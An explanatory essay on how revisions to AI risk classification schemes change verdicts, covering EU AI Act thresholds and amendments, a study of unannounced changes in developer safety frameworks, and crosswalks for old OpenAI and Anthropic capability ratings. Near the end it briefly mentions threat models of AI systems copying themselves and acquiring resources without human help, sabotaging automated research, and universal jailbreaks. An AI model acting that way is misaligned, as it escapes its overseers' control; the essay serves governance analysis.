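# How revisions to AI risk classification schemes change what counts as safe

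## How AI systems are sorted by risk, and what a revision changes

An AI risk classification scheme is a set of rules that sorts AI models or systems into risk categories and attaches duties to each. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains several such schemes, and AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have written their own. Revising a scheme can move a system into or out of a category even if the system itself has not changed.

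A model's training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or steps of arithmetic, used to train it. Under the rule on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks, like those underlying chatbots) is legally presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" if its training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. A model with such capabilities is a systemic-risk model, and its provider (the Act's word for whoever develops a model and puts it on the market) has extra duties. If the EU raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, the presumption would no longer apply to a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the model's abilities and users would be the same.

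A model below the compute threshold could still end up in the category. Technical evaluation can show that it has high-impact capabilities, and the Commission can designate it by decision, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. The threshold stays at 10^25 for now, although Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments have urged an update.

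### Compute, uses and capabilities

A compute threshold is easy to apply, and its duties start early, because a developer can count operations before anyone has tested the model. A provider has two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition or is known to be going to meet it, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. The provider must then manage the model's systemic risks. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

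However, compute only approximates a model's capabilities. *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble (European Commission) calls it "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says the initial threshold should be adjusted as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. Better training methods produce more capable models with the same compute, so a fixed FLOP threshold corresponds to different levels of capability in different years.

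The EU AI Act identifies high-risk systems by what they are for, and the European Commission's *Article 6* page gives two routes. Under the first, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or a safety component of one, and the product needs a third-party conformity assessment. The second covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which fall into eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Software that scores risk can therefore be high-risk when its provider sells it for assessing travellers at a border, but not when its provider sells it for predicting which warehouse shelves will run empty.

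According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, providers of high-risk systems must, among other things, run a risk management process, keep logs, control the quality of their data, arrange human oversight and register the system in an EU database. Under the 2026 amendments, these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

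Developers' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which set safeguards or other steps are required. A framework might, for instance, put a threshold at the point where a model can give a person without specialist training real help in making a biological weapon. It might then require the developer to have stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model in place before release. Whether a model has reached a threshold depends on tests of what it can do and on somebody's judgement of the results. These frameworks are company policy, but the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models now requires a provider's framework to describe who is responsible for overseeing, owning, monitoring and independently checking systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*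 (2026).

The schemes overlap. *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the law as regulating systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The same language model can therefore exceed the compute threshold, be part of a high-risk medical product and fall below every threshold in its developer's framework, with each classification correct under its own rules.

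### What a verdict depends on

A verdict, written V(s, e, r), is the category a scheme assigns to a system s, given evidence e about it and version r of the rules. A change in any of the three can change the verdict.

| What changes | Example | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | Further training before release takes a model from 8 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | No presumption | Presumed systemic-risk |
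| The evidence | The provider of a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP shows, to the Commission's satisfaction, that its capabilities pose no systemic risk | Presumed systemic-risk | Not systemic-risk |
| The rules | The threshold rises from 10^25 to 10^26 for a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Presumed systemic-risk | No presumption |

The second row relies on a provider's right to contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do, as described in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The first row is slightly simplified, since a changed system always brings some new evidence, even if only a new compute count.

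The third row shows reclassification. A revision from r₁ to r₂ reclassifies a system when V(s, e, r₁) differs from V(s, e, r₂), with s and e held fixed. In practice, s and e often change too. If a developer updates a model, runs new tests and adopts a new framework in one month, nobody can tell from the new verdict alone which of the three made the difference. To find out, somebody has to apply the old rules to the new model, or the new rules to the old one.

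The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which holds the EU AI Act's definitions, describes high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models on record. Read literally, this standard moves as other models improve, so a model that matched the leaders at release may trail them a year later, even if nobody has edited the law or retested the model. This shift is awkward to classify, but it seems best counted as a change in evidence, because the record of what other models can do has changed. An auditor who keeps only the model's own test results would miss it.

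### When the system itself changes

The AI Act has a separate term, "substantial modification", for the first row of the table, at least for high-risk systems. It means a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, which is the check that a system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. Such a change usually leads to a new assessment. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the 2026 amendments did not change this definition.

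Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, gives the example of an AI system that sorts patients arriving at a hospital emergency department into high and low priority. A respiratory outbreak changes the mix of patients, so the provider retrains the model overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints for age and changes how the system explains its results. The hospital's own engineers make further changes. The provider says it is still the same system, while many clinicians think it needs a full re-assessment. Ferrario treats substantial modification as the point at which an updated system no longer legally counts as the one the provider assessed. Ferrario argues that the triage system has passed that point unless the provider's documentation allowed for such changes in advance.

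The rules stayed the same in that dispute, but the EU could also have rewritten its list of high-risk uses while the hospital left its system untouched. The system might then have gained or lost the high-risk label with no modification to assess. A substantially modified system has to be tested again because the old results describe an earlier version. If only the classification changes, the old results still describe the system, and somebody has to check whether they cover what the new rules require. Sometimes they will not, for example when a new threshold concerns an ability that nobody tested.

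Many changes to an AI system don't change its risk assessment, so an unchanged assessment is weak evidence that the system itself is unchanged. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) point out in *Update Opacity* that retraining, recalibration and interface changes can stay within the limits of the original assessment and trigger no new one, even though a user may get a different output from the same input. Similarly, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, not every modification or fine-tuning of a general-purpose model counts as creating a new model.

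### The ways to revise a scheme

The simplest revision changes a threshold. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act, a legal act that amends specified parts of an EU law. The act takes effect if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects within three months. Either of them can extend that period by three months. Raising a threshold can only remove models from the category, and lowering it can only add them.

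Changing what is measured can move models both into and out of the systemic-risk category. The Commission may also supplement the benchmarks and indicators it uses to recognise high-impact capabilities. If a benchmark score replaced compute entirely, a small, very efficiently trained model could enter the category on the same day that a large, mediocre one left it. The number of systemic-risk models might hardly change, which would hide how many had been reclassified.

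A revision can also redefine a term without changing the rule that uses it. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation redefined "safety component", the term on which the product route to high-risk status depends. According to the preamble, the old definition was unclear and risked extending the high-risk class too far. The new one ties a component's safety function to its intended purpose of preventing or reducing risks to health and safety. The law firm Abreu Advogados, in *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, therefore tells providers to check whether systems they had classed as safety components still qualify.

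Legislators may add or remove a category, or an entry within one. The Omnibus added two prohibited practices, which have applied since 2 December 2026. They concern AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Commission can itself amend the list of high-risk uses in Annex III, and must review it every year.

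Other revisions keep a category's name but change the duties attached to it. Machinery is the clearest case. The Act divides EU product laws into two groups, Sections A and B of its Annex I, and the Omnibus moved the machinery law from A to B. Under the amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an AI system in a Section B product can still be high-risk, but only a handful of the Act's articles apply to it, and those on risk management, logging and human oversight are not among them. Any such requirements have to come through the machinery law. Parliament had wanted to move every product law in Section A to Section B. The Council Presidency replied, in a negotiating document by the Council of the EU (2026), that sectors such as medical devices, toys and lifts would then be "largely exempted from the high-risk rules".

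New guidance can change how a system is classified even when the legal text stays the same. A system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if, for example, it performs only "a narrow procedural task" and poses no significant risk of harm. The law does not specify how narrow the task must be. The Commission published draft guidelines on high-risk classification on 19 May 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2026), and a provider whose system is near the boundary may well classify it differently after reading them.

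A developer can make every one of these changes to its own framework, and it needs no parliament to do so.

### What "safe" means in a verdict

The EU category closest to "safe" is what the European Commission calls "minimal to no risk", which covers whatever the other categories leave out. When the Commission prepared its proposal for the Act, the estimate was that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements. A system falls into this group because its use appears on no list, and nobody has to examine it to put it there.

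According to *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026), the risks of such systems are "deemed to be at an acceptable level" after legislators weigh the possible harm against the system's purpose, and then the gain from regulating against the burden it would create. Emotion recognition in the workplace illustrates the first step. The Act generally prohibits it but allows it for medical or safety reasons, in which case it counts as high-risk. The intrusion on the worker may be just as great in both cases, but the category differs because the purpose differs. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating it in the official documents, from the original impact assessment to the Commission's guidelines.

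Some "not high-risk" verdicts rest on an assessment of the individual system, not just on its absence from a list. A provider who claims the exemption for narrow tasks must document its assessment before putting the system on the market, register the system, and give the assessment to the authorities on request. But the provider makes this judgement itself and has the most to gain from it. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose methods or adjust measurable features so that their systems are placed in a lower risk category.

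When an AI system is "not in the category", these duties do not apply to it, but it may still be harmful. Much of the confusion about past verdicts comes from reading "not in the category" as "harmless". For example, a specific prohibition of apps that make sexual images of real people without their consent was added to the AI Act in July 2026 but did not apply until 2 December 2026. Such an app did the same harm to the people in the images on 1 December as on 2 December. Its earlier legal status meant only that no such prohibition applied yet. The same mistake is just as easy to make when a revision loosens the rules. Because machinery has moved to Section B, an AI component that stops a factory press when a hand comes too close can now escape most of the Act's high-risk duties, although it is exactly as likely to fail as before.

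## Finding out what changed between two versions

The first step after a revision is to compare the old text with the new one. This is fairly easy for a law, because an amending act is a set of edits. The Digital Omnibus replaces, deletes or adds particular passages of the AI Act, and Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows where. When a developer revises its safety framework, it usually publishes a complete new document, so readers have to find the edits themselves or rely on the developer's account of them.

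### Comparing commitment by commitment

Software can highlight every word that changed between two documents. Most of those changes don't affect what the developer has promised, but replacing "will" with "may" can weaken a promise considerably. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) therefore compares frameworks by commitment, meaning any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, however loosely. A description such as "we test every model before release" counts as a firm commitment, since companies often write their standing policies in the present tense.

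The reviewer lists each commitment in the old version and looks for the passage in the new version that covers the same subject. A passage still counts as a match if it has been renumbered or reworded. The reviewer then searches the new version for commitments that the old one lacks, and assigns every commitment one of six outcomes.

| Outcome | What the comparison turns up |
|---|---|
| Retained | The same commitment with the same force and scope, perhaps in other words |
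| Strengthened | A commitment that covers more, applies sooner, binds more firmly or requires more disclosure or outside involvement |
| Weakened | A commitment that has moved the other way on at least one of these points |
| Removed | No counterpart in the new version or in related documents |
| Relocated | A counterpart only in another document, or among non-binding recommendations |
| Added | A commitment with no counterpart in the old version |

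An edit is a material change if it alters what a commitment covers, when it applies, who it binds, how strongly it binds them, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. For example, Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but since February 2026 it has promised to do so at least every twelve months. If a developer drops an item from a list that begins with "including", Zhu counts the change as material because the old wording guaranteed that item. Dropping an item that followed "for example" doesn't count, since the rule it illustrated still stands.

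A material change can reclassify a model if it sets a new threshold or narrows the scope, but not if it only changes the duties attached to a category.

A commitment that has moved to another document can easily be mistaken for one that was removed. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a plan for auditing the company's security programme, with independent validation and expert attack testing. Version 3.0 doesn't include this plan, but the separate Frontier Compliance Framework has a looser passage about regular testing and independent review. OpenAI's commitments are also in two documents, its main Preparedness Framework and a Frontier Governance Framework for Californian and EU requirements (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone who compares only versions of the main policy will count too many removals and may miss changes made elsewhere.

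### What each kind of record leaves out

Zhu found 19 revisions in which a developer moved from one labelled version to the next. Developers published a redline (the full text with every edit marked) for five of them, an itemised changelog for six, a narrative announcement for four and no account of the changes for the other four.

All four revisions without an account of what changed came from xAI. Its June 2026 revision contained 44 material changes, which readers could find only by comparing the two texts.

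A narrative account is good at giving reasons. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, it offered "some of the thinking behind the changes" and explained at length why it was giving up unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about this revision, but a reader could learn from them about only 28 of the 86 material changes and their direction. The company left out, for example, that it had dropped a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

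An itemised changelog is easier to over-trust because it looks more complete. The change log in OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework has twelve items, but none covers the change to its commitment on external access. The earlier version committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access" for model releases, while the new version keeps only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi warned readers at the time not to rely on the log because it was incomplete. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risks sufficiently. By Zhu's count, OpenAI strengthened 2 existing commitments, weakened, removed or relocated 30, and added 10 new ones, so the promise may be accurate but incomplete.

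A redline shows every edit to a document, but readers still have to work out which edits matter. Anthropic's redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 marks 15 passages. Six are editorial, such as a new date, and the other nine make up five material changes. Anthropic has not said publicly whether two of those five made the commitment stronger or weaker. A redline is also less useful after a complete rewrite, because nearly everything is marked.

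Readers can check all of these records only while the old text remains available. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has an itemised changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three from the site that hosted them, so nobody outside the company can check the changelog against the texts.

Outsiders also keep records. The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes Watchtower, the group's public dashboard of changes to AI companies' safety policies. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. They concluded that outside observers cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without changelogs and justifications. Their scores apply to the versions they read and can become outdated when a framework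 is revised.

### How much change goes unannounced

To measure these gaps, Zhu collected the public versions of the frameworks of all twelve developers that published one after the AI Seoul Summit of 2024, along with each developer's account of each revision. Seven of the developers had published at least two labelled versions. From these, Zhu chose twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. Eight pairs came with an itemised or narrative account of the changes, and the other four, all from xAI, did not.

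For each material change, the test is whether a reader of the developer's account, and nothing else, would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change is announced. It is partially announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, without the direction or substance of the change. It is silent if the account does not identify it even as part of a group. With M for the number of material changes, P for those partially announced and S for those that are silent, the silent revision rate has two forms:

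- strict rate = (S + P) / M
- lenient rate = S / M

OpenAI's revision had 42 material changes, of which 18 were announced, 14 partially announced and 10 silent. The lenient rate counts only the silent changes and is 10 / 42, or 24%. The strict rate also counts the partially announced changes and is (10 + 14) / 42, or 57%.

| Revision | Account | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
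|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | Itemised | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | Narrative | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | Itemised | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | Narrative | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | Itemised | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | Itemised | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
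| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | Itemised | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | Narrative | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The overall strict rate is 64% (95% confidence interval: 59% to 69%). About a third of all material changes are partially announced, meaning the reader knows roughly where to look but not what to expect there. For changes to triggers and thresholds, which matter most for verdicts, the strict rate is 60% but the lenient rate is only 18%. This means developers usually mention that they have changed their thresholds, but often without enough detail for a reader to tell which models the change affects.

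The rate of unannounced changes depends on whether commitments or sections are counted. If a developer edits five commitments in one section and announces only one of the edits, four commitments have changed silently, but the section counts as announced. Counted by section, the strict rate falls to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. These lower rates are more useful to someone who will read every section the developer mentions, while the higher rates are more useful to an auditor responsible for a single commitment.

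The figures also leave out Anthropic's five redlined revisions, whose rate of silent changes is zero by definition because a redline shows every edit. The 64% describes only revisions without a redline. As a check, Zhu traced the small revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 and found that the redline marked all five material changes. Without it, two of the five would have been silent under the strict reading.

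The strict rate is 61% for itemised accounts and 70% for narrative ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhu puts more weight on the number of separate items a developer lists. The rate tends to be lower when there are more items, with a rank correlation of -0.58, compared with -0.24 for the length of the account in words. This evidence is thin because there are only eight pairs, and the correlation shrinks to -0.13 when the number of items is divided by the number of material changes.

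### Which changes go unannounced

Across all twelve pairs, developers made 306 material changes to existing commitments, and 230 of these (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Zhu counts commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another as weakened; without them, the share is 70%. The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments, and including them lowers the share to just under half. A developer that replaces ten old commitments with ten new ones will score badly on the 75% measure even if the new ones are better. None of these figures measure whether a particular loosening was justified.

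Developers mention weakenings less often than strengthenings in their accounts of what changed. Under the strict reading, they leave out 70% of weakenings (130 of 187, including removals and relocations) and 52% of strengthenings (28 of 54). They leave out a larger share of weakenings in seven of the eight pairs, but some of those comparisons rest on very few cases. OpenAI, for example, has only two strengthenings.

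Under the lenient reading the gap almost disappears, at 33% against 30%, so developers are about as likely to leave out a weakening completely as a strengthening. The difference comes from partial announcements, which name the subject of a change but not its direction, and which are more likely when developers loosen a commitment. For example, when Microsoft made its reviews less frequent, it wrote in its changelog that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without saying that the interval had doubled.

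Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is that people who write a changelog tend to summarise the revision by theme, as they understood it, and so leave out individual edits. This would explain the gaps, but not why weakenings are left out more often. The second is that organisations advertise the parts of their formal rules that look good to outsiders, which does predict that pattern. Neither explanation requires anyone to have hidden anything. The staff who write the announcement may simply be prouder of the new tools than of the old promises they replace. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

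### How far the figures can be trusted

Zhu, the author, was the only person who coded the changes. A Claude model helped with the first pass over all 710 commitments, and Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules, checked 244 of them individually. Three fresh runs of the same model gave some different results, so Zhu re-examined 249 commitments, and new runs then coded those again without access to the earlier answers. Zhu has released the material needed for an independent human check, which is especially desirable because Anthropic makes Claude and its own revisions account for 165 of the 392 changes in the table.

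Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty commitments. Their agreement with Zhu's codes was at least 0.92 on whether a change was material and on its outcome, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was only about 0.6 on whether a change was announced, partially announced or silent, which is below the 0.667 customarily required even for tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced.

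The re-examination and the review that followed cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, mostly by reclassifying changes from silent to partially announced, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The claim that most material changes are not clearly announced therefore looks fairly robust, but the lenient rate could well change again under a different coder.

The figures also have no baseline. Nobody has calculated a silent revision rate for airline safety manuals or bank risk policies, for example, so 64% could be unusually bad or quite ordinary.

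### Files replaced under the same version label

Sometimes a framework's text changes without a new version number. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer changed the text of a framework file but kept the same web address or version label. Most of the changes were trivial, such as Google DeepMind correcting the spelling of a contributor's surname and Microsoft repairing some broken characters.

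In March 2025, Meta replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a substantively different file, also called version 1.1. The company deleted the words "match or" from the statement of what the framework covers, so it now applied only to models that exceeded the capabilities of the leading ones, not to those that equalled them. Meta also changed the condition for withholding a model from release, replacing a reference to a "catastrophic outcome" with one to a "threat scenario".

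An audit note that a model was "outside the framework, version 1.1" is therefore ambiguous. In the notation V(s, e, r), the rules r changed while their label stayed the same, so two auditors could cite the same version and reach different verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake. Auditors can easily prevent this ambiguity by saving the file they used, with the date and a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the file that will almost certainly differ if a single character changes. If they didn't save it, the Internet Archive may have a copy, and 14 of the files in Zhu's collection came from there.

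### What the law requires

Two sets of rules now deal with revisions of safety frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also deals with revisions, in particular in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. The code is voluntary, but providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

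| | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duty | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Providers of systemic-risk models that sign the code |
| Regular review | At least once a year | At least every 12 months once a model is on the market, and sooner if there is reason to doubt the framework |
| What must accompany a change | A justification, if the change is a "material modification" | A changelog describing how and why, a version number and a date, for any update |
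| Deadline | Publication within 30 days | Access for the Commission's AI Office within five business days of internal approval |
| What the public gets | The modified framework, possibly with redactions | A summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk |

California's rules require more public disclosure than the EU code. A developer may redact trade secrets or security details, but it must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. A developer that fails to publish a compliant document faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's Attorney General can sue. Under the EU code, the regulator gets more information, since the AI Office sees the unredacted text, but the code does not specify how much of the changelog the public will see.

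SB 53 does not define "material modification". The phrase applies to the framework as a whole, so a developer might argue that a change to one commitment among sixty is not material. Even when the duty clearly applies, the justification must explain why the developer changed something but need not list everything that changed. The EU's "how and why" goes further, but a signatory could probably satisfy it with an entry as general as Microsoft's.

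There is no sign yet that the Californian duty has made accounts more complete. According to Zhu, the strict rate was 60% for the three revisions finished before 2026 and 67% for the five finished after. That difference means little with so few revisions, and Zhu does not claim that the law had any effect either way.

### Requiring a complete list of changes

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change to a commitment, and the direction of each change, in a form that readers can check against the text. For Anthropic's version 3.0, the list would have had 86 entries.

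Compiling it should take little work. The people who revise a framework have both versions and know what they intended, and Zhu traced 710 commitments with no human helpers. A developer's lawyers may be the greater obstacle, because each entry marked "weakened" is a public admission. A wrong entry might also violate SB 53, which prohibits misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The law exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so an honest mistake should not be ruinous, but developers are still likely to draft entries cautiously.

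A more serious worry is that requiring developers to list every loosening could discourage good revisions. A developer might put off correcting a rule that turned out to be pointless, or write vaguer commitments from the start so that there is less to list later. Vagueness is already a problem, since several developers have replaced a number in a threshold with general words. Nobody has tested whether requiring a list would make the problem worse.

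Disagreement over which changes are material seems to be a limited obstacle. A developer would have to judge whether a change is material and in which direction it goes, and Zhu's coders mostly agreed on both questions. They had trouble agreeing on whether an account had announced a change clearly enough, which a complete list of changes would largely settle. However, the coders all used the same rulebook, and a company with an interest in the answer may read that rulebook differently.

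Developers could also comply in form only. Zhu points to redlines that mark every edit without flagging the material ones. A developer could group twenty changes into one entry, describe them with neutral verbs such as "updated" and "clarified", or move commitments to a companion document that the duty does not cover. It could also publish a perfect list but take down the old version, so that nobody could check the list against it.

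A well-drafted rule can close most of these gaps. It could require one entry per commitment, showing the old and new wording side by side and stating plainly whether the commitment has been strengthened, weakened, changed in both directions, removed or moved elsewhere. It could cover every document that contains safety commitments, including files that were replaced but kept their old label, and require developers to keep earlier versions online. For a small revision, a redline that flags the material edits and notes their direction would be enough. Developers could still omit changes, but the AI Office receives the full text of every update from the code's signatories, so it could check a sample of commitments against a developer's list without requesting more information.

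## Translating old verdicts into new capability levels

When a developer redefines its capability thresholds, its old verdicts stay in circulation. System cards, the documents in which developers report how they tested a model and what they found, still rate models "medium" or place them below thresholds that have since disappeared. A crosswalk is a table that states, for each category of an old scheme, what it corresponds to in the new one. It gives each old verdict one of three results:

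- The verdict carries over if the old evidence also supports a matching verdict under the new definition.
- It needs new testing if the old evidence leaves the question open.
- It has no counterpart if the new framework has no category for that ability.

### How to build a crosswalk

The reviewer first has to find out which version of the framework the developer applied. Developers don't always give the version number, but the reviewer can usually identify it by comparing the date of the verdict with the dates each version took effect.

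The next step is to compare the definitions. If every model that meets the new threshold would also meet the old one, the new category is narrower. "Not reached" then carries over, because a model that fell short of the old threshold must also fall short of the new one. "Reached" does not, because the model may have qualified only through the part of the definition that the developer cut. If every model that meets the old threshold would also meet the new one, "reached" carries over and "not reached" does not.

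| New category compared with the old | Old verdict "reached" | Old verdict "not reached" |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower | Needs new testing | Carries over |
| Wider | Carries over | Needs new testing |
| Partly overlapping | Needs new testing | Needs new testing |
| Abolished | No counterpart | No counterpart |

"Needs new testing" sometimes means only rereading the old results, if the developer published enough of them.

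Two definitions can look alike but rest on different threat models, or assumptions about who might cause harm and how. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) includes a threshold for models that can help people with a basic science background make weapons. To apply it, Anthropic compares what such people could achieve with full access to the model and with the online resources of 2023. It assumes they have funding and up to a year, but no specialist expertise. If a revision moved the baseline to 2026, the same model would appear to add less, and might no longer be judged to have reached the threshold.

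The reliability of an old verdict also depends on the quality of the test behind it. After a year under its first policy, Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it was unlikely to have underestimated its models by much. Still, weak tests tend to understate a model's ability, so their "reached" verdicts are more reliable than their "not reached" verdicts.

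Finally, the reviewer considers how near the model came to the threshold. A model that was far below the old threshold will usually stay below a moderately different one, but a small change of wording can change the verdict on a borderline model. The margin also shrinks with time, because people find better ways to use a model after its release. Version 2.2 required a full reassessment after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. A "not reached" verdict from early 2024 may therefore be out of date even under the rules that applied then.

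Version 2.2 committed Anthropic to treat a model as having passed a threshold if the company could not show that the model was far enough below it. A crosswalk should list these verdicts separately as "not ruled out", rather than as "reached" or "not reached". Otherwise, anyone who copies them into the new table will record a precaution as a finding that the model passed the threshold.

### OpenAI's old "medium"

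OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. The second version, from April 2025, keeps only the High and Critical levels and applies them to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework and left it to other policies, such as its rules for users.

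OpenAI released o1 in December 2024. Its system card rates the model medium overall, medium for persuasion and CBRN weapons, and low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. The overall medium can be translated as "below High" in some of these four areas, but not in every one.

Translating old verdicts works fairly well for biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI rated o1 Medium because the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat but could not enable non-experts to create one. In the second version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The old High level covered much the same ability, so o1's verdict carries over as "below High".

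A difference in the threat model makes this less certain. The new definition compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, while the old one compared it with existing resources, which by late 2024 arguably included other chatbots. The same help looks larger when compared with 2021 tools, so a model that was just below the old high level might reach the new one. A careful reviewer would therefore reread o1's test results against the 2021 baseline. The radiological and nuclear part of the old rating has no counterpart, because the second version sets no High or Critical threshold for those weapons.

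The persuasion rating has no counterpart in the April 2025 version either. OpenAI had found that o1 could write arguments about as persuasive as those of human writers on the same topics, and the revision did not change that ability. The revision would matter more for a more persuasive model. The first version barred the release of a model rated high in persuasion with its safeguards in place, but the second has no persuasion threshold.

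The old and new definitions of High in cybersecurity don't match exactly, but o1 was rated Low, two levels below the old High. That margin makes it safe to translate the rating as "below High" under the new definition.

Model autonomy is harder to translate. Its closest successor is AI self-improvement, where a model reaches High if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. The old category focused more on whether a model could operate, copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The two overlap because both depend on coding ability, but each covers abilities the other doesn't. A Low in autonomy makes a High in self-improvement unlikely, but ruling it out requires tests of research work.

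These translations work in only one direction, because "low" and "medium" both become "below High". A reader who compares a 2024 system card with a 2026 one may think that "below High" is a safer grade than "medium", when OpenAI has only stopped reporting the difference between the lower grades.

The top level is called Critical in both versions. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote that a model may reach Critical in cybersecurity, which belongs in the "not ruled out" column of a crosswalk. That statement is about one model, so it does not change o1's old rating.

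### What "ASL-3" covers at Anthropic

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) have changed meaning more than once. In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, the term applied both to models and to the safeguards around them. Since version 2.0, from October 2024, it has applied only to safeguards, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). An "ASL-2 model" in an early document is, in later terms, a model that needs ASL-2 safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) applied this translation to the company's own models by requiring all of them to meet the ASL-2 standards.

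Under version 1.0, a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help would automatically have needed stronger safeguards. Version 2.0 turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", at which Anthropic would test the model further and speed up its preparations. A model with the same ability would still receive a "reached" verdict, but that verdict would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards.

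A smaller edit changed the ASL-3 Security Standard, which covers the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Before version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the standard excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from its scope. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, defined as people who have access to the systems that process the weights or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 safeguards later that month, when it released Claude Opus 4.

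Anthropic said it made the edit because its main worry about weapons was large numbers of people using an unguarded model. It thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. For automated research, it was worried about sabotage by the AI system itself, which does not depend on theft. These reasons are plausible for those two threats, but they would be weaker for a threat in which a single thief with the weights could do great damage.

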